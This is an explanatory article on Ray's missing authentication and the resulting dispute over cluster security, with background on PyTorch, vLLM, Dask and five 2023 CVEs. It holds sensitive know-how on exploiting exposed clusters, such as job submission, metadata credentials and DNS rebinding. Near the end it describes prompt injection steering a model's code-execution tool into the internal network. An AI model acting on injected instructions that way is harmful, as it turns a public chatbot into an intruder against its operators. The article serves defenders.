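# Security weaknesses in distributed machine-learning frameworks: Ray and the dispute over who should protect the cluster

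## How a machine-learning cluster runs code in the cloud

Ray is an open-source distributed framework, meaning software that splits a program's work over many computers and coordinates them. It runs Python programs, and the computers it runs as one system form a cluster. Companies and research groups use Ray to prepare data, train machine-learning models and serve the finished models to users. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it, and several of them founded Anyscale, which sells a managed version.

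A distributed framework runs the code it receives. Ray's designers assumed that only trusted people could reach it, and for years Ray had no built-in way to check who had sent a job. Security researchers have treated the lack of this check as a vulnerability, while Ray's developers have answered that whoever operates the cluster has to protect it. Much of the disagreement depends on what a cluster is for, how code travels through it, and what that code can access once it runs.

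### Why one machine is not enough

One reason to spread a model across several machines is its size. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, more than any single accelerator chip can hold. Training needs several times that much additional memory, because the machines must also store the corrections they are about to apply to the parameters.

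The other reason is time, and here the usual remedy is data-parallel training, in which every worker holds a full copy of the model and reads a different share of the data. The arithmetic, as Ray's glossary sets it out, is simple. With N workers and D examples, each worker handles D/N of them. Each computes a gradient, the direction in which to nudge the parameters, on a batch of B examples. The workers then average their results,

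g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

and all apply the same g, so that one step draws on N × B examples. Sixteen workers with batches of 64 learn from 1,024 examples at a time.

The copies stay identical only if every worker has the average before it goes on. This exchange, called an allreduce, is sensitive to delay. In *Ray*, the paper that introduced the framework, Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues (2017) timed a one-gigabyte allreduce across 16 machines at about 1.2 seconds. When they added a few milliseconds of delay to the tasks, performance fell by nearly half. This result gives designers a reason to minimize delay between machines, and every check on a message adds a little.

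Moritz and colleagues designed Ray mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting in a simulated world and must simulate, train and serve its current model at the same time. They calculated that a cluster of 200 machines with 32 processor cores each, running tasks that take 5 milliseconds, would run (1 s / 5 ms) × 32 × 200 = 1.28 million tasks a second. Software has to decide where each task runs, move its inputs there and repeat it if the machine fails. Research teams had been writing this software anew for each project, and Ray was meant to give them one system they could reuse.

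Ray hides most of the details of running code on a cluster from the user. In *Chrono::Ray*, Slaton and Negrut (2026) describe marking an ordinary Python function as remote and letting the framework handle the rest. The same code runs on a laptop or in the cloud. Slaton and Negrut are mechanical engineers, and they used Ray without modification to run a lunar lander simulation instead of a machine-learning training loop. Ray can run any Python function, which is a large part of its appeal.

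### One job, from laptop to result

A Ray cluster has one head node, which coordinates the rest, and any number of worker nodes. According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, the head node can run tasks like any other node but also hosts the processes that manage the cluster. One of these, the control store, is a central directory of which machines belong to the cluster and where things are. Another, the autoscaler, adds worker nodes when tasks request more resources than the cluster has and removes them when they sit idle. Because it adds nodes based on requested resources rather than actual use, a job that requests more chips can cause the cluster to rent more machines, within the operator's limits.

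Every node, head or worker, runs a raylet, a system process that schedules work and manages data on that machine. The node also runs worker processes, which execute the user's functions, and hosts part of the object store, which holds data in memory for any task that needs it.

These parts talk over numbered network ports. The defaults in Ray's configuration guide are as follows.

| Default port | Machine | What listens there |
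|---|---|---|
| 8265 | Head node | Dashboard and Jobs API |
| 10001 | Head node | Ray Client, for interactive work from a laptop |
| 6379 | Head node | Control store |
| 10002–19999 | Every node | Worker processes |
| 52365 | Every node | Dashboard agent, which serves HTTP requests on each node |
| Random | Every node | The raylet's own services |

Ray's dashboard, a web page for watching and debugging the cluster, runs on port 8265. The same address also serves the Jobs API, the web interface for submitting programs to run on the cluster.

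Suppose an engineer has a folder containing one short script, taken from Ray's quickstart guide. The script defines a function that returns a greeting and calls it remotely. A command-line tool on the engineer's laptop uploads the folder and sends an HTTP request, the kind a web browser sends, to port 8265 of the head node. The request contains what Ray's overview of the Jobs API calls an entrypoint, which is the command to run, and a runtime environment, which lists the files, packages and settings the program depends on.

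The entrypoint can be any shell command that the account running Ray has permission to execute, not just one that starts a Python program. The sample request in Ray's reference for the HTTP interface uses a one-line command that prints a word. Unless the request specifies otherwise, the command runs on the head node, which coordinates the other machines. Ray also copies the uploaded folder to every node.

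The process that runs the script is the driver. When it reaches the remote function, a longer sequence begins, which Ray's *Task Lifecycle* traces for version 2.48:

1. The driver turns the function into a string of bytes, using a Python format named pickle, and puts the bytes in the control store under a key.
2. It writes a specification of the task: which function, with what arguments, needing what resources. Small arguments travel inside the specification. Large ones go into the object store, and a reference takes their place.
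3. It asks a raylet for the lease of a worker process. The raylet either grants one or replies with the address of another raylet to try.
4. The driver sends the specification straight to the leased worker.
5. The worker fetches the bytes from the control store, turns them back into a function, does the same with the arguments, and calls the function.
6. A small result goes directly back to the driver. A large one stays in the object store until somebody asks for it.

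The greeting then appears in the script's output, which the head node streams back to the laptop. If the engineer had closed the laptop in the meantime, the job would still have run until it finished or failed.

Moritz and colleagues illustrate the object store with a task that adds two objects, a and b, held on different machines. The scheduler looks up both locations in the control store and sends the task to the machine that holds b. That machine copies a across, adds the two and stores the sum, and the driver's machine fetches a copy when the program asks for the answer. Ray's scheduler has changed since 2017 (the leases described above replaced a two-level scheme that had a global scheduler at the top), but it still follows the principle of sending work to where the data is. This requires machines to accept functions and data from one another readily.

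No component on this route examines what the code does. According to Ray's *Security* page, the framework does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and S3 is Amazon's file storage.) Security specialists use the term remote code execution for running commands of one's choice on someone else's machine over a network. In most software this is about the worst flaw there is, but Ray is designed to allow it. A stranger's request to the Jobs API can be identical to an engineer's, byte for byte, so only the sender's identity distinguishes an attack from legitimate work.

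### PyTorch and vLLM

PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write neural networks, has a distributed package that does less than frameworks that hand out functions. An operator or a launcher starts the same script on every machine, and each process receives a number, called its rank. The processes find one another through a small key-value store at an agreed address. They then mostly exchange arrays of numbers in collective operations such as allreduce, often through NCCL, Nvidia's library for moving data between its chips.

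Inference engines, which serve finished models, have a similar problem. vLLM, a popular engine for language models, can split a model that is too large for one chip by giving each chip either a slice of every layer or several consecutive layers. The chips pass intermediate results to one another for each piece of text the model produces. Separate messages carry users' requests and the engine's instructions between processes.

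One framework can also run on top of another. For example, vLLM can use Ray to place its processes across several machines. According to an answer in the forum thread *vLLM cannot connect to existing Ray cluster*, vLLM must then run on a Ray node, because it looks for a file that Ray writes only on its own nodes. An operator who only meant to serve a language model may therefore also be running a Ray cluster, with all the ports in the table above.

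### What surrounds a cluster in the cloud

A firewall normally sits between a rented machine and the internet, with rules written by the customer about which addresses may connect to which ports. According to Ray's *Best practices for deploying large clusters*, users need to reach only the dashboard and the Ray Client server, both on the head node, while the nodes need a far wider range of ports among themselves. Sensible rules would therefore open the wide range between nodes, the two head-node ports to the team, and nothing to the public internet.

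Many operators run Ray on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers across a pool of machines. Each Ray node runs as a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, and an object called a Service gives the head pod a stable internal address. The Service's type, set by one word in a configuration file, determines who can connect. A ClusterIP Service is reachable only from inside the Kubernetes cluster. A NodePort Service opens a port on each underlying machine, and a LoadBalancer Service gets an address from the cloud provider, often a public one. In its instructions for Ray users, Alibaba Cloud says to keep the dashboard on a ClusterIP Service and never to make it a LoadBalancer.

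An engineer outside the cluster's network can still reach the dashboard without opening its port to everyone. Ray's dashboard guide describes port forwarding, in which the engineer logs in to the head node over SSH, the standard encrypted login, and the connection carries traffic from port 8265 on the engineer's laptop to the same port on the head node. On Kubernetes, the engineer can use a built-in forwarding command, or operators can set up an Ingress, a gateway for outside web traffic, which the guide advises them to restrict to trusted sources. Some vendors build such restrictions into their platforms. Red Hat, for example, has announced that OpenShift AI 3.0 enforces network isolation and authenticated access around Ray clusters by default.

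The cloud also supplies a machine with credentials. A training job usually has to read data from storage and write the trained model back. So that operators don't have to enter a password on each new machine, the large providers run a metadata service, which a program on a virtual machine can reach at a local address, typically 169.254.169.254. The operator attaches a role to the machine that might, for example, allow it to read the training data and write to the model folder. When a program requests credentials from the metadata service, it receives temporary keys with the role's permissions. Standard cloud libraries do this automatically, which is why a script that opens a file in cloud storage often contains no password.

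The metadata service grants keys to a program based on the machine it runs on, so a stranger's job on a Ray node can obtain the same keys as the engineer's unless the operator has blocked jobs from reaching the service or given them narrower credentials. The potential damage depends on the role's permissions. A role that can read only one folder exposes only that folder, but operators in a hurry often grant more access than a job needs, and then one submitted command can reach storage and services well outside the cluster.

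Valuable data also passes through the cluster's memory and disks, including the training data and the model's weights, the learned parameters that may have been expensive to produce. Engineers also put secrets in a job's runtime environment, which Ray's dashboard guide describes as common. These are often cloud keys, database passwords or tokens for outside services. Recent versions of Ray hide the values from browser requests, but the command-line tools and the Python interface still return them in plain text. Anyone who can query the cluster, including its other users, can therefore read a user's secrets.

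### Localhost and 0.0.0.0

Whether a stranger can connect to port 8265 depends first on which of the machine's addresses the program behind that port listens on. Engineers call this choice binding, and the setting is easy to overlook. The address 127.0.0.1, or localhost, always refers to the machine itself. The Linux manual page *ip(7)* defines 0.0.0.0 as shorthand for every address the machine has.

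A head node might have the private address 10.0.0.5 and also receive traffic that the cloud provider forwards from the public address 203.0.113.7. Three people try to open its dashboard: an engineer logged in to the head node, a colleague on another machine in the private network, and a stranger on the internet. If the dashboard listens on 127.0.0.1, only the engineer succeeds. The other two fail even if the firewall allows all traffic, because the dashboard isn't listening on an address they can reach. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, the colleague can open it too, and only the firewall can keep the stranger from reaching the Jobs API.

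Ray's dashboard binds to localhost by default, a cautious setting, according to Ray's *Cluster Management CLI*. In the cloud, though, operators have good reasons to change it. A container's localhost is separate from that of the machine it runs on, so a dashboard bound there cannot be reached from outside the container. Ray's dashboard page therefore lists setting the host address as mandatory in Docker, the most familiar container software, and uses 0.0.0.0 as its example. The sample Kubernetes configuration in Ray's cluster guide also uses 0.0.0.0.

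That sample also specifies a ClusterIP Service, so copying it does not by itself put a cluster on the internet. A cluster is exposed when anyone on the public internet can reach its control interface, which takes a further step, such as creating a public Service or a firewall rule that admits every address. But an operator who has followed the documentation exactly has already removed the first barrier, the binding of the dashboard to localhost. On a cluster of several machines, that binding protects only the dashboard, because the control store and the workers still have to accept connections from other nodes.

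### Terms for protection and disclosure

People who argue about Ray's security often use "secured" to mean four different things. One is authentication, which means checking who is making a request. Ray can do this with a shared token from version 2.52.0 onward, and according to Ray's token guide, the check is on by default for every cluster as of version 2.61. Another is authorization, which means deciding what an identified requester may do. Everyone who holds a shared token can do everything, so an operator who wants to let one colleague submit jobs to a cluster and keep another out needs an additional mechanism. Kubernetes roles can provide one, as shown in Ray's guide to Kubernetes access control.

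Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering traffic. Ray supports TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, for messages between its components, but leaves it off by default because it noticeably slows small workloads. Ray requires certificates from both ends of a TLS connection, which also provides some authentication. However, TLS covers only the internal channels, not job submissions, which arrive by HTTP. According to Ray's security page, encryption does not replace a closed network. An encrypted connection can still lead to an untrusted party.

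Isolation means keeping things apart, whether a cluster from the internet or one job from another. Ray can run many jobs at the same time on one cluster, but its security page says that it does not try to enforce isolation between them and recommends separate clusters for work that must be isolated. Ray also groups jobs into namespaces, which prevent name clashes but do not isolate the jobs. In effect, the documentation places Ray's security boundary, the line inside which a system trusts every request, around the whole cluster.

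Researchers who find a flaw in such software usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately and delay publication for an agreed time so that the developer can prepare a fix. A CVE record is the public entry that gives a software vulnerability its common identifier. CVSS is a formula that scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, gives Ray's default of leaving token authentication off a severity score of 9.3. Its advisory, *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh. The score reflects that an attacker can strike over a network with little difficulty, without an account or help from a user, and can then read, alter or shut down what is on the cluster. It does not account for how many clusters an attacker can reach, which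 depends on the firewalls and Services around them. VulnCheck classed the problem as an insecure default and noted that the vendor planned to turn on token authentication.

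## The case for securing the cluster from outside

Before Ray had a token check, Anyscale argued that the framework did not need one. It made this argument in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), published on November 30 after security researchers had released five vulnerability reports about Ray. Anyscale said it had already fixed four of the five flaws, which it called bugs rather than vulnerabilities. It considered the fifth, Ray's lack of authentication, neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

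### Anyscale's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ray's main purpose is to run whatever code its users send. Anyscale describes this as remote code execution offered as a service.
2. Anyone who can send an HTTP request to the dashboard can therefore already make the cluster run any command.
3. If a bug lets the same person run a command by some other route, such as a malformed web address, that person has gained nothing.
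4. So the dashboard lies inside Ray's security boundary, and the barrier that keeps attackers out has to stand around the whole cluster.

Suppose an engineer with access to a cluster finds that a malformed address makes the dashboard run a command. The engineer could already run the same command by submitting it as an ordinary job, so fixing the bug makes Ray tidier but doesn't limit what the engineer can do.

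Software companies often reason this way about bug reports. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2026) describes a report that an attacker could switch off two security features by editing certain Windows settings, called registry keys. Only an administrator can edit those keys, and administrators use them to set the security policy. The article compares the report to calling a door lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

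Ray differs from this example in an important way, because Windows itself checks who is an administrator and the person in the example has already passed that check. Ray in 2023 had no authentication of its own, so someone else had to keep strangers out of the dashboard.

The difference matters most for the fifth report. A stranger who finds an open dashboard gains nothing from the malformed-address bug, but only because Ray would run the stranger's code anyway. Anyscale cannot use that fact to excuse the missing authentication, because it is true only when authentication is missing. To defend leaving authentication out, the company must also assume that the operator trusts everyone who can reach the cluster. Anyscale did not claim that this is always true, but told users to ensure it by keeping untrusted machines, and the public internet in particular, away from the cluster.

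### Why not add a check anyway?

Anyscale wrote that it had seriously considered making Ray ask for a password but held back because it feared giving users "the facade of security". An operator who knows that Ray does not authenticate users has a strong reason to put a firewall in front of it, but may put that off if Ray shows a login prompt.

The worry has some basis. vLLM's operators can set an API key, a password that programs send with each request, but according to vLLM's security guide, the server checks the key only on one group of its web addresses. Other addresses run the same model without a key, and one lets any caller pause it. vLLM's developers warn operators not to rely on the key alone, but someone who set a key and never read the warning could easily believe that the key protected the whole server.

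Still, Anyscale offered no evidence for this prediction about how operators behave. People can misjudge a firewall as easily as a password. vLLM's key also leaves some interfaces unprotected, which is a reason to build a check that covers all of them.

A better reason to secure the cluster from outside is that authentication does little once a job has started. In Apache Flink, another distributed framework, used mostly to process streams of data, a job can start processes, open network connections, read and write local files, and do anything else the operating system permits, according to Flink's security page. Flink's developers chose not to restrict this because restrictions would also stop legitimate work. An operator who wants to limit the damage from a bad job therefore needs containers, network rules and cloud credentials with limited permissions, even if the framework checks its users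 carefully.

But Flink's developers disagree with Anyscale's about unauthenticated users. They fully trust authenticated users who submit jobs, and they name unauthenticated access to the cluster's interfaces as the threat Flink protects against. There can still be a reason to authenticate users when a framework runs arbitrary code by design.

### The duties that Ray's developers hand to others

Ray's security page defines three roles around a cluster. Developers write code that runs on Ray, platform providers supply the machines, and users see only the application's output. The page assigns the security duties to developers and platform providers.

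Platform providers have to run Ray in a controlled network and give developers a safe way to open the dashboard. Access to the dashboard, the Jobs API and Ray Client needs strict network controls, a separate service that checks identities, or both. Developers have to run only code they trust and build their applications knowing that Ray will execute any code it receives.

Closing off job submission alone would not be enough, because code can also arrive through the dashboard's other web interfaces or hidden in data. Ray's machines exchange pickled objects, and unpickling them can run code. A port that seems to carry only data therefore needs as much protection as the Jobs API.

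Developers and platform providers share responsibility for keeping jobs apart. If a company has one project that trains on medical records and another that tries out software packages from the internet, a developer has to notice that the two should not share a cluster, and the platform provider then has to supply a second one. Otherwise, Ray will run both jobs on the same cluster.

This division of labor works well in a company with a platform team, but less well for a researcher who rents three machines for a weekend or a developer who starts Ray on a laptop. Ray's developers mention local clusters when they describe the developer's role, but a laptop has no platform provider, so its owner has both sets of duties, perhaps without knowing they exist.

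### What other frameworks' developers tell operators

Anyscale's position was common in its field. The *Security Policy* in Debian's copy of PyTorch 2.6.0 limits the library's distributed features to internal communication. These features have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking it, so anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the person running PyTorch. The security policy for Google's machine-learning library, TensorFlow, describes TensorFlow's server for distributed work in almost the same words.

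vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed features, so it inherits their weaknesses. Its developers call all communication between nodes "insecure by default" and tell operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. Dask, a framework that spreads Python calculations over many machines, has the shortest policy of the four. Dask's *Limitations* warns that the framework enables remote execution of arbitrary code, tells operators to host workers only within networks they trust, and calls this standard among distributed computing frameworks.

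| Framework | Protection for traffic between machines | What operators have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | None | A network closed to untrusted parties |
| TensorFlow's server | None by default | The same, plus isolation between tenants |
| vLLM | "Insecure by default" | An isolated network and a firewall, with a proxy in front of the public interface |
| Dask | Optional TLS certificates | A trusted network |

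The developers of both PyTorch and TensorFlow say they left out authorization and encryption for performance. That is a fair reason for traffic between workers, where Moritz and colleagues found that a few milliseconds of delay can hurt performance, but a poor one for leaving the Jobs API open, since a single request may start a job that runs for hours. Anyscale did not rely on the performance argument in 2023.

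These policies also determine what the developers treat as a vulnerability. PyTorch's developers do not count anything in that part of their policy as a vulnerability. TensorFlow's developers count a problem only if it arises in a use they have described as safe. They leave it to operators to isolate tenants (the separate teams or customers who share a server) and do not count problems caused by a lack of isolation.

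Other organizations then follow the developers' lead. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* lists a flaw in PyTorch's distributed package as a "Non issue" because PyTorch documents the feature as intended only for internal communication. vLLM's developers declined to fix a flaw that let an attacker run code on a multi-machine deployment. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, the flaw had a severity score of 8.0. It affected only an older engine that was already off by default, and fixing it would have required extensive changes. The developers told anyone still using that engine across several machines to make sure the network was secure.

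This agreement among the policies shows that an experienced operator in 2023 had good reason to expect a distributed framework to need a closed network. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement is safe, because the policies are not independent judgments. PyTorch's wording closely matches TensorFlow's, and vLLM's guide repeats PyTorch's main points. "Internal use only" is also a harder rule to keep for Ray, because people need to open its dashboard from their own computers, while PyTorch's distributed processes communicate mostly with one another.

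Dask's developers have added protection that does not depend on a trusted network. Dask supports TLS with certificate checks. Its tool for starting clusters on cloud machines, where an operator is least likely to know who else is on the network, secures connections by default. The tool's documentation gives a trusted private network as one reason to turn this off.

### How platform builders protect Ray

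Red Hat has built one of the most complete versions of security from outside into OpenShift AI 3.0, its commercial machine-learning platform. Red Hat calls the arrangement a controlled network environment and describes three protections:

- A Kubernetes network policy, a rule about which pods may exchange traffic, confines traffic to the Ray cluster and blocks other pods.
- Mutual TLS, with certificates at both ends, authenticates and encrypts messages inside the cluster. A program called cert-manager issues the certificates.
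- A gateway admits people to the dashboard if they have already logged in to OpenShift.

Under these rules, a stranger who tries to open the dashboard from the internet sees OpenShift's login page. The network policy drops traffic sent directly to the head node from another team's pod. A program that gets past the policy still cannot connect to Ray's internal services without a certificate. An engineer who has logged in can open the dashboard without entering another password.

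Red Hat tightened these rules over time. *RHOAIENG-5089*, a task in the company's public issue tracker, called for a policy allowing web traffic to the head node only from the KubeRay controller or from a pod in the same Kubernetes namespace. (KubeRay is the software that creates and manages Ray clusters on Kubernetes, and a namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes cluster.) Under that policy, any program in the same namespace could still have submitted a job. The version in OpenShift AI 3.0 limits traffic to the Ray cluster itself.

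At its best, securing the cluster from outside protects even a data scientist who has never read Ray's security page, and it lets the company manage everyone's access through one login. Ray itself has to do very little. However, this arrangement does not limit what a job does after it starts, so a careless or malicious engineer with a valid login remains a danger.

Google's advice has a similar limit. In *How to secure Ray on Google Kubernetes Engine*, Bernsen and Thomas (2024) recommend giving each Ray cluster its own namespace, with network policies and caps on processors and memory. They suggest using Google's Identity-Aware Proxy to check users and groups before a request reaches Ray. They also advise against giving Ray's pods a token for the Kubernetes control interface, because Ray jobs should not normally need one. But they warn that these measures are enough only for trusted code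 and for teams that trust each other with their data. They recommend that other teams consider separate Kubernetes clusters.

Operators who assemble these protections themselves have more work. Red Hat has been contributing its changes to KubeRay, and Anyscale's *Introducing KubeRay v1.6 and v1.7* (2026) lists Red Hat engineers among the contributors. KubeRay 1.7 can generate network policies and obtain certificates automatically, but both features are in alpha and off by default.

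The network policies are also easy to get wrong. In their guide to the feature, Ray's developers warn that a pod can start before Kubernetes applies its policy, which leaves a short period when all traffic can pass. They advise operators to block traffic across the namespace beforehand. The strictest setting also stops workers from looking up the head node's address, so the cluster will not start until the operator adds an exception. A cluster that adds machines automatically may need another exception, and the correct form depends on the networking software, so a rule that works on Amazon's Kubernetes service can fail on another system.

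Critics of Anyscale recommend much the same precautions as the company does. Bishop Fox (2023), a security firm that reported flaws in Ray, advised users to put clusters on isolated networks and to connect through an SSH bastion, a guarded machine that serves as the only way in. If people must reach the dashboard from elsewhere, the firm suggested putting it behind a reverse proxy, a server that relays requests to it, and requiring a login there. The two sides disagree about whether Ray should also protect operators who have not taken these precautions.

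### When an untrusted party can reach the cluster

Anyscale's argument holds only if the operator trusts everyone who can reach the cluster. The most obvious way this condition can fail is through a mistake in a firewall or a Service. In early 2024, after the security firm Oligo reported attacks on Ray clusters, Anyscale described the clusters as misconfigured and released a tool for finding open ports. The tool uses a program on the cluster to list Ray's ports and a server outside to try connecting to them. It can miss an exposed cluster, because a firewall may forward traffic to Ray's port from an outside port with a different number. It can also raise a false alarm, because it does not check whether the program behind an open port is Ray or whether that program requires a password.

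Those who favor securing the cluster from outside can reasonably reply that a misconfigured cluster is the operator's failure, just as an unlocked office is the tenant's. But that reply doesn't apply when the operator has followed the instructions and the software doesn't behave as described.

One of vLLM's services, which moves stored model data between machines, could run code hidden in the messages it received. The developers meant the service to be reachable only at a private address that the operator chose. But according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, a PyTorch component it used listened on every address the machine had, whatever the operator entered. A separate firewall could still have blocked outsiders, but an operator who relied on the address setting had a service open to more machines than intended, with no obvious sign of it.

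The premise can also fail inside a closed network, because a trusted machine can relay a request from an outsider. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), written for Anyscale after the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as exploited, describes how a web page could use a developer's browser to send requests to Ray running on the same laptop. The attacker uses DNS rebinding, changing the address behind a web domain so that a visitor's browser contacts a private machine. The browser then treats the attacker's page and the local dashboard as parts of the same site.

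Ray tried to block requests from web pages by rejecting any request whose User-Agent header, which identifies the software sending it, began like a browser's. Scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that header, so an attacker could run commands on a developer's laptop if the developer simply opened a malicious page or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement.

This case weakens the 2023 argument more than a misconfigured firewall does. The developer had not exposed Ray to the internet, and the attack could work even if the dashboard listened only on localhost, because the request came from the browser on the developer's own machine. The attacker could not otherwise have reached the dashboard, so the bug did give them a new capability.

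Language models create another route into the trusted network. vLLM can connect a model to a tool, off by default, that runs Python code the model has written. The tool runs the code in a container, but by default the container has no network isolation of its own. vLLM's developers warn that the code may be able to reach the cloud's metadata service and internal services such as PyTorch's distributed ports. An outsider might influence what the code does by planting instructions in text that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. If an operator has enabled the tool, a member of the public who can only type messages to a chatbot may therefore be able to act from inside the network.

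In a large company, the people who can reach a shared cluster over the private network may include contractors, staff in unrelated departments and anyone who has taken over one of their laptops. An operator may trust the contractors and staff with ordinary network access but not want them all to run commands on a machine that holds cloud credentials.

### How Anyscale's position moved

Even in 2023, Anyscale conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as one of several independent protections (defence in depth). It still believed that no organization should depend on controls inside Ray. The clusters that Anyscale hosted for customers already had authentication. This was consistent with its argument, because Anyscale was the platform provider for those clusters, but it meant that paying customers had a protection that other users had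 to build themselves.

The promised feature took about two years. When it arrived, Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described authentication as a missing layer in Ray's security and wrote that the older approach had been sufficient for trusted environments but was not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted clusters. This was a considerable change for Anyscale, which in 2023 had declined to call the same gap a bug and had made no exception for cloud-hosted clusters, a very common way to use Ray.

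By August 2026 Anyscale was recommending tokens on developers' own machines as well as in production. Saglam described isolation and authentication as complementary. Saglam acknowledged that every host and service inside the boundary is in effect authorized to submit work, and therefore advised operators to draw the boundary as tightly as the work allows. Ray's developers have since turned the token check on by default, beginning with local clusters in version 2.59.

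Ray's developers still tell operators, on the project's security page, to enforce security and isolation outside the cluster. They present token authentication as an addition to a controlled network, not a replacement for one.

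## The case that missing authentication is a vulnerability

Anyscale had declined to call the fifth flaw even a bug, but Bishop Fox reported it as missing authentication and rated it critical. The firm filed it under critical functions that anyone can use without authentication, an entry in the catalogue that security professionals use to classify software weaknesses. On this view, Ray's purpose makes the gap worse, because checking who sent a command matters more in a program that runs any command it receives than in most other programs.

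Protect AI (2023), a security firm that pays outside researchers for bug reports through its huntr program, complained that many machine-learning tools come "out of the box" with flaws that let a stranger take over the system. Sierra Haex, a researcher who used huntr, submitted two reports on Ray's missing authentication around the time Bishop Fox contacted Anyscale. Neither report had any effect, because Anyscale maintained that Ray was behaving as designed.

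### Why a warning is not a control

These critics want software to be secure by default, with protections that stay on unless a user turns them off. Ray had one such protection in 2023, the dashboard's binding to localhost, but operators in the cloud often have to remove it, and Ray had no login to keep others out once they did. Anyscale responded to the disclosures partly by adding warnings to Ray's documentation about exposing its services.

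A firewall blocks strangers even if nobody has read about it, but a warning works only if the operator reads it, understands it and acts on it for every new cluster, and if no colleague later undoes the work. Oligo Security found that the industry experts it spoke to about Ray did not know the dashboard contained the Jobs API. An operator who thinks the dashboard only displays charts has little reason to guard it as closely as a login to the machine.

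Oligo did not say how many experts there were, and it sells software that detects attacks, so this is only weak evidence about operators in general. Its statement that Ray's dashboard always listens on 0.0.0.0 is too broad, since the default is localhost. But ready-made deployment templates do often change that setting, as the firm said, and an operator who copies one may never see the warning.

The critics also object that a single mistake can let a stranger take over a cluster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of operators leave a hole in their firewall. If Ray runs commands from anyone who gets through, strangers can take over 2% of clusters. If Ray also requires a token, and 10% of operators turn it off or leak it, the share falls to 2% × 10% = 0.2%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because operators who misconfigure the firewall may also be more likely to mishandle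 the token.

The same numbers can be used to judge Anyscale's worry that a login would make operators careless about firewalls. If tokens protected nine clusters in ten, firewall mistakes would have to rise tenfold, from 2% to 20%, before the login did more harm than good, which seems unlikely. Harm is easier to imagine if tokens are off by default and only one operator in ten turns them on, because operators might hear that Ray now has authentication and assume that theirs is working. A rise in firewall mistakes from 2% to just over 2.2% would then cancel the benefit.

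Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication in 2025 but left it off by default. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-34351*, Jonathan Leitschuh considered the fix for the missing authentication incomplete for that reason. GitLab gave the default a severity score of 9.8 in *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) and classed it as both an insecure default and a missing step in authentication.

### What CISA and its partners ask of manufacturers

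Official guidance supports much of the critics' argument. CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from six other countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) in April 2023, four months before Bishop Fox contacted Anyscale. The agencies urged technology manufacturers to put security first in product design and to protect users out of the box at no extra charge.

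The guidance has three principles for manufacturers. They should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes rather than leave the burden to customers alone. They should be radically transparent and accountable, including about flaws. Their senior leaders should make security a priority and organize the company to support it.

An expanded edition followed in October 2023. Carahsoft (2024), a technology vendor that summarized it, distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. A product is secure by design if its makers build it to reasonably protect against attackers trying to access devices, data and connected systems. It is secure by default if it can resist common attack techniques as delivered. Connecting to an open port and making a request is among the most common techniques, so a cloud deployment of Ray in 2023 met the secure-by-default standard only if someone had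 added protection around it.

In an alert that DefendEdge reposted, CISA later applied the principles to web management interfaces, the pages administrators use to control a system. Ray's dashboard is one such interface.

Anyscale was fairly transparent. It answered Bishop Fox's advisory within three days and openly explained why it had not fixed the fifth flaw. Oligo Security later praised Anyscale's security team for responding quickly and cooperating fully.

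Anyscale did less well on the principle of ownership, because giving authentication only to paying customers is hard to reconcile with the agencies' request for protection at no extra charge. Anyscale could reply that people who download Ray for free are not its customers, and that the login on its hosted service was part of the hosting and never a feature of Ray. The guidance is also advice rather than law, and it is hard to apply to free software.

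### The five flaws

The 2023 reports described five flaws across several parts of Ray. Its developers had fixed four of them by version 2.8.1, released on December 1.

| CVE record | Part of Ray | What Ray failed to check | What a stranger gained | Who reported it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6019 | Dashboard's profiling page | Whether text from a web address was safe to put in a command | Commands on the dashboard's machine | Sierra Haex, through huntr | Fixed |
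| CVE-2023-6020 | Dashboard's static files | Whether the requested file belonged to the web page | Any file on the server | An outside researcher, through huntr | Fixed |
| CVE-2023-6021 | Dashboard's log viewer | Whether the requested file was a log | Any file the dashboard's account could read | Dan McInerney, then Bishop Fox | Fixed |
| CVE-2023-48023 | Dashboard's log proxy | Whether the requested address was a proper source of logs | Web requests sent from inside the network | Harry Ha, then Bishop Fox | Fixed |
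| CVE-2023-48022 | Jobs API and Ray Client | Who was making the request | Any job on the cluster | Bishop Fox and Haex, separately | Disputed, with optional tokens from version 2.52.0 |

The profiling page shows which parts of a program use the most processor time. It inserted the name of an output format from the web address into an operating-system command. As a description on Packet Storm explains, Ray did not validate the name first, so an attacker could replace it with a command of their own. The attacker needed no account, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database gives the flaw, *CVE-2023-6019*, a severity score of 9.8. *Ray cpu_profile command injection*, a module by byt3bl33d3r and Takahiro Yokoyama for the attack-testing tool Metasploit, credits Haex, listed under a username, with discovering the flaw.

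Two of the other flaws let a stranger read files. One was in the folder the dashboard uses to serve fixed content such as images and scripts. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-6020* (2023), it let an attacker read any file on the server without authentication.

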